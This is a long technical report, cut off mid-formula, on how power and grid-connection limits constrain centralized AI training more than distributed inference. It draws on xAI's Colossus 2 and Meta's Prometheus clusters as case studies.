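# Why power limits bind centralized AI training more than distributed inference

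## How training, reinforcement learning and inference use electricity

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centers. These chips use a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, expects the electricity use of all data centers to roughly double between 2025 and 2030, to about 3% of world demand. Electricity use at data centers built for AI rose by 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

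Developers first train a model, then improve it through reinforcement learning, and then run it to answer users. In some of this work, thousands of chips must exchange data every few seconds, so developers prefer to keep them on one site, which must then draw all its power from one point on the grid. Other work can be split into pieces that barely need to communicate, and a company short of power can place those pieces wherever a grid has some to spare. How much this difference matters depends on how long it takes to bring power to one site and on what data the chips must exchange.

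### Measuring a data center's power

Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A 1 GW load that runs all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) equates this with the demand of 313,000 median American homes.

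A data center's quoted power can mean IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) calculate in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* that a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 GPUs needs 28.4 MW of IT power. Each GPU draws up to 700 W, and its share of the processors, memory, storage and network switches brings the total to 1,389 W. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). At a PUE of 1.25, the cluster draws about 36 MW from the grid when every machine runs at full power, and 28 to 29 MW on average if the equipment runs at 80% of its rating, as Patel and colleagues assume.

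Racks have grown much denser since then. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an October 2025 article from the research group Epoch AI, budgets 196 kilowatts of facility power for one Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs. That allows 132 kilowatts for the rack and a tenth more for other computing equipment, multiplied by a PUE of 1.35. At that rate, a gigawatt of facility power runs about 5,100 racks, or 367,000 GPUs. A gigawatt of IT power would run about a third more, so it matters which one an announcement means.

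### From the power plant to the rack

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from power plants to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Distribution lines then carry it to homes and small businesses. A data center of about ten megawatts can connect to the distribution system, but much larger ones usually connect at transmission voltage and often need their own new substation.

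Interconnection is the study, approval and construction required before a new load or power plant can connect to the grid. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026) explains that a large customer in the United States typically gets firm service, meaning the utility plans to meet its expected demand in every hour of the year. The utility therefore studies how the new load would affect the surrounding network and builds the equipment needed to serve it. It may also need more generation, and in some regions the wait for new power plants determines when the load can start.

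American Transmission Company, which owns lines in the upper Midwest, expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months. It expects construction to take another 18 to 60 months if a line must be extended, for a total of two to six and a half years. Construction is the longer part of this estimate, though Kahrl and Frick also write that studies are generally the slowest step.

One Virginia project illustrates the pace of connecting a large data center to the grid. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Local Plan* (2026) includes a data center in Stafford County that needs a new 230-kilovolt substation. The request has a 2023 reference number. The customer asked for service from July 2027, starting at 26 MW that summer, and the utility projects about 214 MW by 2029. Some of the time from 2023 to 2029 is due to the customer filling the building gradually, but this is an easy case because the utility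 would extend two existing lines by only about 0.3 miles.

### How long large loads wait

No national statistic measures how long data centers wait for power. Kahrl and Frick found little public information on timelines or costs for large loads, and most utilities do not publish their queues.

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that interconnection requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months. That figure very probably describes power plants, not data centers, because it closely matches the medians in *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025), which covers plants and batteries applying to feed the American grid. The median time from request to operation was 55 months for projects completed in 2024, and 56 months for projects of 200 MW or more over a longer period. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026), a paper on training across several sites, also uses the generator queue as evidence that individual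 data centers cannot get power in time. The queue only partly supports that claim, because a new load that fits within existing generation does not have to wait for a new plant.

The wait to connect a generator to the grid has not shortened much. The median now exceeds five years, according to the American Public Power Association, a utility trade group, citing figures that Rand's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory updated in July 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a somewhat shorter wait of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, for plants that began operating in the first half of 2026.

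*Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, Center for Strategic and International Studies, July 2026) reports that data center developers in some regions wait up to seven years for power, which is the best 2026 figure but only an upper bound. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* (2024) gave the same figure for Dominion, the utility that serves much of Virginia, but only for data centers that need more than 100 MW. News From The States reports that Dominion takes about ten requests of that size at a time and caps each project at 300 MW, so a gigawatt campus would need at least four such projects.

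There is good evidence that larger power plants wait longer to connect to the grid. The evidence for loads is thinner and comes mostly from one utility's rules. Longer waits for larger loads would still make sense, because a small load may be able to use existing equipment, while a very large one nearly always requires new construction.

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules allow faster grid connection and protect other customers from the cost. Majkut and colleagues scored each operator on five criteria and judged only 6 of the 30 results plausibly sufficient, so they expect several years of piecemeal reform.

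Some developers build gas plants on site. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the load, or 1.3 to 1.7 GW for a 1 GW campus. Gas turbines are scarce, so building on site may not be faster than connecting to the grid for large projects, and most data center developers still prefer the grid.

### What the chips have to exchange

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, trains the model to predict a very large body of text. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, compute how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change to improve the predictions, and combine their results before any chip starts the next batch. The list of proposed changes is called the gradient. Epoch AI estimates that a very large future run would repeat a step of about five seconds 1.8 million times over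 100 days.

All the chips work on the same step, so the slowest connection limits the speed of all of them. According to Mehboob and Zink, a GPU waiting idle at a synchronization point still draws 25% to 35% of its peak power.

The time to send something over a link has two parts, which Mehboob and Zink write as

T = 2d/c + D/B

where d is the distance, c the speed of the signal, D the amount of data and B the bandwidth, meaning the data the link carries per second. The first term is the round trip. In optical fiber it comes to about 10 milliseconds for sites 1,000 km apart, which is small next to a five-second step. The second term does the damage. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits each its gradient is about 10.7 trillion bits, and an ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second would need 18 minutes to send it once. To finish in a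 quarter of a second the link would need more than 4,000 times that bandwidth. Pretraining over a slow link is possible in principle and useless in practice, unless the sites exchange much less or much less often.

Inference is running a finished model to produce output. One complete running copy of a model, called a replica, usually occupies several chips because a large model does not fit in the memory of one. Those chips constantly exchange intermediate results as they generate each piece of text. Separate replicas do not need to exchange data, so one can run in Ohio and another in Oregon, and a slow connection to a user delays only that user's answer. The delay is usually minor. At the distances Epoch AI considers, moving a data center closer to users would save at most around 25 milliseconds on responses that take seconds to begin.

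Reinforcement learning combines training and inference. After pretraining, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or proving a theorem, and each attempt is called a rollout. A checker scores the rollout, and a trainer adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to do what scored well. Generating rollouts is inference, and any number of replicas can do it separately. The trainer's computation is closely coupled, as in pretraining.

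The replicas send back rollouts, which are far smaller than the parameter updates they receive. A rollout of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) takes up perhaps 40 kilobytes and crosses the same 10-gigabit link in a tiny fraction of a millisecond. The updated parameters for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 take the full 18 minutes. But the replicas can keep generating with the previous version while the new one arrives, so a slow link makes the rollouts somewhat out of date without stopping the work. Experiments have to determine how out of date they can get before learning suffers.

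### Splitting the work of one model

No single chip can pretrain a large model, so engineers split the work across many chips, using one of several methods that put very different demands on the links between them.

With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same update. They communicate only once per step, and the volume depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each group has processed. Engineers can reduce this communication by using bigger batches, compressing the gradient, or letting each group take many steps before synchronizing. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism across several nearby buildings.

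Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers of the model to different groups of chips. Each group computes its layers and passes the intermediate results to the next, and corrections flow back the other way. Several pieces of the batch can be in progress at once, so a short delay between groups does not halt training. The traffic grows with every token processed, and the groups cannot exchange data less often because each needs the previous group's results to begin its own work. Mehboob and Zink call the method inefficient and brittle over ordinary long-distance networks. They also report that Microsoft splits models between distant sites over dedicated links, so the obstacle is the cost and quality of the link rather than distance itself.

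Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across chips, which must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue. A common layout does this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. If a 60-layer model had its chips split between two sites 1,000 km apart, one forward pass would involve 120 exchanges at 10 milliseconds each, or 1.2 seconds of signal travel. During inference the model makes a forward pass for every token it generates, so a 500-token reply would take ten minutes. This is why engineers keep the chips of one replica together, even though different replicas can be anywhere.

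In practice, tensor parallelism stays within a rack or a few neighboring racks. Patel and colleagues, writing about 2024 hardware, give a maximum cable length of 20 meters between the switches of Nvidia's fastest chip-to-chip network, and a rule of thumb that a cluster's racks should sit within 30 meters of the network core. Longer optical cables exist but need more expensive transceivers. Large pretraining runs combine all three methods, with tensor parallelism innermost and data parallelism outermost, so the natural place to split a run is between the data-parallel groups.

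### The site limit and the system limit

Electricity supply can limit AI development in two ways. The site limit is the most power that utilities and developers can deliver to one location by a given date. The system limit is the most power that a grid or country can supply to new loads by that date, wherever they are.

Suppose a grid has ten sites that can each take 200 MW by next year, and enough spare generation for 1,500 MW of new load. A job that has to stay at one site can use 200 MW, while one that divides freely can use 1,500 MW. In general, a single-site job can't need more power than the largest site limit. A job that divides freely can need more than that, as long as it stays within both the sum of the site limits and the grid's total limit on new load.

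The claim under examination is that tight coupling exposes a job to the site limit, while work that can be split faces mainly the system limit. Pretraining is the main example of the first kind, and inference and rollout generation are the main examples of the second. Work that can be split still faces some site constraints, because even a small site requires a connection and each replica has to fit within a site. Patel and colleagues point out that a training cluster does not need to be near its users, so a developer can look for the best site anywhere. The developer has much less freedom to spread a pretraining run across several sites.

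Site limits probably bind in the United States at the scale of gigawatts. John Ketchum, the head of the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI notes that even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt or change its plans, since several smaller contracts in different regions are easier to resell.

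The limit on the power system as a whole is harder to locate. Gillett argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it to them, which is consistent with published estimates of tens of gigawatts of headroom for loads that accept occasional curtailment. Mehboob and Zink are more pessimistic, noting that American data centers used 100 terawatt-hours more in 2023 than in 2018, while the country's total generation rose by only 2.3. But generation follows demand, so a flat total does not show that plants could not have produced more. The queue of generators waiting to connect is better evidence of future supply problems. Berkeley Lab counted 2,061 GW of plants and storage seeking connection at the end of 2025, but only 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 had come online by then. Such slow growth in supply would eventually constrain work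 split across sites too.

The claim could also fail if data-parallel pretraining can run across distant sites at an acceptable cost. Epoch AI thinks it can, though it expects developers to fill single campuses first because they are simpler to run. If so, the site limit partly reflects developers' preference for simpler operations. In 2024, Patel and colleagues drew a sharper contrast, arguing that training is limited by the need to put GPUs together and inference by the total capacity of each region. They expected inference to become the larger workload in time, which would make the system limit matter more than the site limit for the industry's total power use.

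## Colossus 2: supplying nearly a gigawatt to one campus

xAI, now part of SpaceX, began building the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in early 2025. By June 2026 it had an estimated 946 MW of IT power, and in September it was the largest operating AI data center that Epoch AI tracked. By November it ranked second in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 MW and ahead of OpenAI's Abilene campus at 824 MW. The order of the top two is uncertain because Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and chip counts, and expects only about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

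When construction began, no utility had offered xAI anything close to a gigawatt, so the company built its own supply. That makes Colossus 2 a good case for studying how far a developer in a hurry can raise a site's power limit.

### How xAI got the power

xAI had already tried the method at Colossus 1, a smaller data center across the city. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a history pieced together from satellite images and filings, describes how utilities gave Musk's team timelines of several years. The team brought in mobile gas generators and started its first chips in September 2024, four months after the generators arrived. The city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, was supplying 150 MW by May 2025, and xAI later removed many of the temporary turbines.

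Land clearing at Colossus 2 began on February 28, 2025. That May, the city utility was still studying options between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, and xAI had not submitted a final request.

The data center stands a few hundred meters north of the Mississippi border. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy power plant site across the border in Southaven, and xAI ran medium-voltage lines from the site to Memphis. According to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), this moved the air permit out of the Tennessee county that had handled Colossus 1. Mississippi let the company run trailer-mounted turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit.

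Capacity then grew quickly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the first 239 MW of IT power was running by October 2025, less than eight months after the land clearing, and gives estimates of 490 MW for April 2026 and 946 MW for June. American Transmission Company gives a range of two to six and a half years for connecting a large load to the grid, which is longer than this entire buildout.

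The generating fleet grew alongside it, from 27 turbines and 495 MW at the end of 2025 to about 59 turbines and 1.3 GW in mid-May 2026, by Cleanview's count. Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.4 to allow for cooling and losses at a company like xAI, so 946 MW of IT power means about 1.3 GW at full load. The turbines could roughly match that peak but left almost none of the 30% to 70% reserve that the IEA recommends. The batteries on site help, and a data center seldom runs at its peak. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports 720 Tesla Megapacks (container-sized batteries), counted from a July satellite image.

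In March 2026 Mississippi's Permit Board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines, with a total capacity of 1.2 GW, to replace the temporary ones. xAI had installed none of the permanent turbines by May.

Grid power came last. On August 20, 2026, the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility for the region, approved a request for more than 100 MW from the affiliate that owns the site. SpaceX agreed to build the transmission lines and transformers. On November 29, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was being connected at 500 kilovolts, for "almost a gigawatt of additional power", as quoted in Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). TVA publicly welcomed SpaceX as a customer and mentioned the batteries on site, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). It gave no figure in megawatts, so the near-gigawatt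 figure is Musk's claim.

Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027, which comes to a little over 2.1 GW with the same factor of 1.4. The permanent turbines and a full gigawatt from TVA would barely cover that. If TVA supplies only a little over 100 MW, xAI must find about 800 MW elsewhere, and the other turbines it has been using were supposed to be temporary.

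### The lawsuits over turbines and noise

In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI and its affiliate under the federal Clean Air Act, alleging that they installed the Southaven turbines between August and December 2025 without the required permits. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the NAACP estimated emissions of about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, a year from at least 27 turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of over 5,000 tons. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

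xAI's defense is that Mississippi's regulator told it in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt, because they sat on trailers and would each stay less than a year. When the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction in May 2026, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June in the lawsuit over its gas turbines, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). In October the Justice Department also asked for a declaration that it could end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

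On October 19 the court refused a Justice Department bid to stop the case, and on October 30 Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI of its view, but held that the court was not bound by that view and that the plant was not a mobile source. The suit can go ahead, but Brown did not decide what xAI owes.

The permanent turbines have fared better. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed their permit in April, but the Permit Board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

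Neighbors have brought a separate proposed federal class action over noise. They say the plant has lowered their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. A judge would still have to certify the residents as a class.

### Why developers want sites this large

Larger training runs need more chips working together, and for now the simplest way to provide them is a larger site. Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that the record computing capacity for a single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, measured in H100-equivalents (one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU).

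Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s, or roughly 140 MW of IT power at the 1,389 W per GPU that Patel and colleagues calculated for such a cluster. Twenty-one months later, Colossus 2 had 946 MW. Power at xAI's leading site therefore grew nearly threefold a year, while its computing capacity grew nearly fourfold.

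These are the sizes of sites, which limit how large a single-site training run can be but don't show how large any run is. For example, xAI, Anthropic and the coding tool company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so its 946 MW are unlikely to be devoted to a single job. Some of the work there could probably have run elsewhere.

The largest training runs may soon need more power than a single site can supply. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that, on current trends, the largest run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 needs about 850 W per H100-equivalent, so a run of that size on similar chips would take about 2.1 GW of IT power. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is the only data center in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking due to become that large, and it is not due to reach 2,263 MW until 2028. More efficient chips will reduce the power needed, and the projection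 is only an extrapolation. Still, a developer keeping to the trend in 2027 would have no single site large enough and would need to link several, as Meta has done with Prometheus.

### Why synchronized chips are a difficult load

A large pretraining job is also hard to supply with power because its chips all pause at once to exchange gradients, so their power use rises and falls together. An H100 cuts its draw by about 80% almost instantly when it stops to communicate. A job on 50,000 GPUs might use 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training racks.

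*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a similar calculation for 100,000 H100s. Each chip draws 700 W when busy and about 100 W when idle. With 90% efficient power supplies, grid demand differs by 667 W per chip between the two states, or 66.7 MW for the cluster.

The timing of these swings matters as well as their size. The generators on a large grid turn in step, but groups in distant regions rock slightly against each other, usually less than once a second. A load that pulses at the same rate can make the rocking worse, just as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher. Training steps that last one to ten seconds make the load pulse at 0.1 to 1 hertz (cycles per second), the range where this happens. The five-second step that Epoch AI assumed for a very large run would make it pulse at 0.2 hertz.

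Engineers can estimate the size of the push by treating the load as a square wave, high during computation and low during communication. Any such wave is a sum of smooth waves, and the slowest of them, which repeats once per training step, has the amplitude

a = (2Δp/π) · sin(πd)

where Δp is the swing per chip and d is the share of the step that the chips spend computing. With Δp = 667 W and d = 0.8, this gives 249 W per chip and 24.9 MW for 100,000 chips. The amplitude is largest when d is one half, at about 425 W per chip. A job that spends half its time waiting for the network therefore disturbs the grid more than one that waits for a fifth of it.

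Real load curves are less regular because the chips also pause when they save a copy of the model to storage, and a network fault can leave them idle for several seconds. Demand can also collapse when a long job ends and no other work is waiting. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) explains that inference has smaller fluctuations because fewer servers act in unison. Thousands of replicas answering different users are unlikely to pause at the same instant, so inference is easier to supply even when it uses as much power as training.

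Both hardware and software can smooth these power swings. *EasyRider*, a design for a rack power supply, absorbs them locally, so that demand on the grid shifts gradually over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that makes each GPU do filler work, drawing up to 800 W, so that its power use does not collapse during communication. On a large training cluster, the program removed the pulses completely, but it used electricity on calculations that served no other purpose.

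Power swings are harder to handle at an off-grid site, which has no large network to absorb them. At Colossus 1, demand fluctuated by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and such oscillations twist the shafts of turbines and generators and wear them out. xAI responded by installing 150 MW of batteries, Holbrook and colleagues report.

Swings in load can also make the turbines pollute more. The low-emission burners in modern gas turbines work properly only above about half of full output, or 35% with upgrades. Below that, nitrogen oxide and carbon monoxide emissions rise sharply. The turbines also have to provide services a site normally gets from the grid, including the surge of current that lets a circuit breaker detect a short circuit. Turbines and engines can deliver five to ten times their normal current during a fault, while batteries and fuel cells can deliver at most about twice theirs.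 For these reasons, *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) favors a mix of on-site sources over gas turbines alone.

### Whether on-site generation removes the site limit

On-site generation has gone from an xAI experiment to common practice in about two years. In October 2025, Epoch AI noted that no planned AI site had more than 1 GW off the grid. By September 2026, OpenAI was about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, for a total of at least 2.1 GW of engine capacity. Microsoft signed for over 5 GW of on-site capacity across its projects in the first part of 2026.

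Holbrook and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026 alone. They expect only about 3 GW of American IT capacity to be powered on site by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis sells this data and has backed on-site gas since 2025, so some caution about its figures is reasonable. But even by those figures, far more power has been ordered than will be running by then, and most of the difficulty is in getting the ordered equipment running.

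For the richest developers, money is the smallest obstacle to supplying this much power. A power plant for an off-grid data center with 1 GW of IT power costs about $5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that inference on 1 GW can bring in up to $100 billion a year, which would repay the plant in under three weeks. That comparison assumes that customers will keep buying everything the chips can produce, and it doesn't apply to a training run, which earns nothing until the model is in use. Developers without a wealthy tenant struggle to raise the deposits for equipment, because lenders want a signed customer and customers want a credible schedule.

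Turbine manufacturers now have no open delivery slots until after 2030, partly because utilities want the same machines. Developers can buy an earlier slot from someone else, and in one deal the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% with all costs included. Many developers are switching to gas engines like those at Shackelford County, since utilities want fewer of them and manufacturers are adding capacity. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines there, plans to expand its manufacturing capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

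Gas is plentiful in the United States but hard to deliver in these quantities to one place. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a site for OpenAI with 1.3 GW of IT power, was supposed to have a new pipeline by August 15, 2026, but no route had been approved by then. The pipeline company now says the pipeline will be ready in February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect it in April or May, and don't expect the full 2.45 GW of generation to be running until mid-2028.

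Air permits may limit the size of sites more than anything else. Regulators consider what a plant would emit running at full output all year. Above 250 tons of any one pollutant, a gas turbine plant usually needs a full federal review, which can add years. Above 100 tons, it needs a separate federal operating permit. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with well-controlled emissions of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour reaches 250 tons at about 259 MW.

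At that rate a 1 GW plant would emit about 965 tons a year, nearly four times the threshold. Ten 100 MW plants in different places would emit the same total, but each would stay just under 100 tons and avoid both requirements. In Dallas and Houston, where the air fails a federal standard, the threshold for the stricter review is 25 tons, which about 26 MW of generation would emit. Work that can be split among sites has a permitting advantage even when its operator builds its own power plants.

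Developers have tried to get one site's power plant permitted as separate systems. In November 2025, Project Jupiter's developer applied for two, each with proposed emissions just under 250 tons a year. One could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer asked for a legal cap of 248.9. New Mexico's regulator replied that it could not enforce a limit so close to 250 tons. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. The state's supreme court then paused the permit process in August 2026.

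xAI's shortcut may not be open to many others either. The federal exemption for portable equipment covers engines but not large turbines, as the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026, and the Southaven suit is over the state rule that xAI relied on. A border site next to an old power plant is also hard to come by.

On-site generation raises a site's power limit a good deal but doesn't remove it. It gave xAI nearly a gigawatt in 16 months, and the company then sought more power from the Tennessee Valley Authority. Many developers treat their own plants as temporary until they can connect to the grid, because a grid spreads the cost of reserve capacity across many users.

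SpaceX now talks of adding about 13 GW of data center capacity in 2027. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) think this is possible and identify more than 9 GW of it, including 3.6 GW already under construction across several sites. SpaceX's planned 6 GW campus in Cochise County, Arizona, would again depend on the grid, and Voltgrid News reports that the company would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades there.

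## Meta's Prometheus and other training clusters spread over a region

Meta wanted about as much power as xAI but obtained it in smaller amounts across several buildings. Its Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, occupies conventional data centers, halls leased from other companies and large weatherproof tents. Fiber-optic cables connect them so that one training job can use chips in several buildings. Each building needs only tens of megawatts, which is much easier to find than a gigawatt at one connection.

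### Assembling the buildings and their power

In *Meta Prometheus*, an entry in its data center directory, Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had 471 MW of IT power at the end of August 2026. It projected 676 MW for the end of November, the figure now given in the directory's overview, and expects 1,022 MW in the third quarter of 2028.

Meta (2026) was more optimistic in March, when it expected Prometheus to reach 1 GW by the end of the year. Most of the gap may come from the difference between IT power and facility power. If cooling and losses add 40% to IT power, as Epoch AI assumes for xAI, 676 MW of IT power means about 950 MW of facility power.

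The cluster has grown unevenly. It had 76 MW of IT power in October 2025 and 368 MW by January 2026, nearly all of it in permanent buildings. It then added no capacity until the summer. Five tents looked structurally complete by mid-May, but the gas plant beside them, Socrates South, was still under construction. An infrared drone video from August 31 showed four tents running, with about 139 MW of the plant's turbines in operation. Another twelve tents to the north looked finished that day but had no power. Epoch AI expects six of those to start once a second plant is ready, and the other six once a third plant, due in 2028, is ready.

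At Prometheus, Meta can put up buildings faster than it can supply them with power, even when it needs only 200 MW at a time. A tent takes about three months to put up (Morales, 2026, *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*). *Building the Backbone of AI* (@Scale, 2026), by two Meta network specialists, lists 19,008 GPUs and 34 MW for each tent. Six tents would need 204 MW, and Socrates South has a capacity of 200 MW, so Meta seems to have sized the plant for one group of tents, with batteries as the only reserve.

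Meta had earlier moved all the work out of five neighboring data centers to get enough power and cooling for 129,000 H100 GPUs, Converge Digest reports. At the 1,389 W per GPU that Patel and colleagues calculated, that cluster needed about 180 MW of IT power. A later Meta cluster of 83,000 newer GPUs takes up five 30 MW buildings, according to *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026).

Connecting the buildings in New Albany was a large construction project. It used 2.1 million kilometers of fiber within a 10 km radius, with more than 200,000 fibers on each path. Crews dug trenches up to 20 feet deep along almost every road in the business park and laid 36 conduits. Some are empty for now, because burying spare pipe was easier than getting permission to dig again. The contract was signed in late 2024, and fiber to the first site was completed in early 2026. That is faster than most large grid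 connections, but slower than putting up a data center tent.

### The network between the buildings

Inside a data center, layers of switches connect the GPUs. Meta connects its buildings with one more layer, which it calls backend aggregation. Meta calls a group of data center buildings a region, and Prometheus contains more than one region. In a February 2026 engineering post, Meta gives the capacity between a pair of regions as 16 to 48 petabits (16 to 48 million gigabits) per second.

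Each GPU in the first generation of Prometheus racks can send 800 gigabits per second, so 16 petabits per second is enough for 20,000 of them to send at full speed. At that rate, the gradient of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could cross the links in under a millisecond, compared with 18 minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection.

Even so, the links can't carry everything the GPUs can send. Engineers describe the shortfall with an oversubscription ratio, which is the most that the equipment below a link could send divided by the most the link can carry. Meta's ratio is typically about 4.5 to 1 between a building's network and the aggregation layer. If every GPU sent data out of its building at once, each would get roughly 180 gigabits per second instead of 800.

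Training tolerates limited bandwidth between buildings because most of its traffic stays within a building. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard, describes how Meta arranged jobs of about 100,000 GPUs. Tensor parallelism stays within a zone of a building, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and only data parallelism crosses between buildings. With that layout, 11.3% of the traffic was between buildings. Even a link oversubscribed 8 to 1, the highest ratio on that network, could carry 12.5% of what the GPUs can send.

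Average traffic may not show the burst at the end of each step, when all the groups need to combine their gradients. Meta spreads this burst out by having the groups exchange each layer's gradient as soon as they have computed it, while they are still working on the earlier layers. Meta's method also divides one copy of the parameters among the groups, so each group fetches the parts it lacks ahead of time. The chips are idle during only one layer's exchange.

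### What distance does to delay and buffering

A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber. On Meta's network, 99% of messages arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. Distance causes more trouble by changing how much data is in transit than through these delays.

When a switch is about to run out of memory, it signals the sender to pause. Data keeps arriving while that signal travels back and while the data already sent travels forward, so the switch needs room for a full round trip:

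M = B × 2d/c

where M is the memory needed, B the bandwidth of the link, d the distance and c the speed of the signal. For one 800-gigabit link, this comes to 2 megabytes at 2 km and 100 megabytes at 100 km. Meta therefore puts switches with deep buffers on its long links and keeps the switches with small buffers close to the GPUs.

Losing a packet also forces more data to be resent over long distances. Under the usual recovery method, the sender resends the lost packet and everything after it, which on a long link can mean all the data in transit. Li and colleagues found that packets between Meta's regions were lost more than 20 times as often as packets inside a building. Spreading traffic over several routes also gets harder with distance, because packets arrive out of order and the receiver has to hold many more of them. In conference slides on this problem, Meta (2025) gave power constraints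 as a frequent reason for spreading GPUs over large distances.

Delay slows small messages the most. If a sender waits for one message to arrive before sending the next, its speed can't exceed the message size divided by the delay. An 8-megabyte message sent over 500 km, with a delay of 2.5 milliseconds, can't exceed 3.2 gigabytes per second, whatever the link's bandwidth. Li and colleagues tested this on real hardware by connecting two clusters with spools of fiber up to 500 km long. Transfer times rose mostly linearly with distance, and larger messages made much better use of the link. In one of their simulations, with 1,024 data-parallel groups and 62 exchanges per step, a delay of one millisecond slowed training badly because each transfer carried little data and spent most of its time in transit.

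It is less clear how far Prometheus extends. The fiber project covers a radius of 5 to 10 km, and Epoch AI treats the whole cluster as one data center because, by its rule of thumb, a data center's buildings lie less than 10 km apart. But *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) describes the network in Meta's October post as spanning more than 100 km. Both could be right if the network also reaches sites outside New Albany. For even longer distances, Meta is building separate regional backbones, which *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) lists alongside backend aggregation.

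### Which part of the work should cross the gap

Meta puts data parallelism between buildings, but Li and colleagues compared this with putting pipeline parallelism there and found that the best choice depends on the type of model.

The answer turns on how much data each method sends. Take a layer of width H whose inner calculation has width F. Leaving out how the chips within a group divide each exchange, the data-parallel groups send roughly

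4H² + 3HFE numbers per layer in each step

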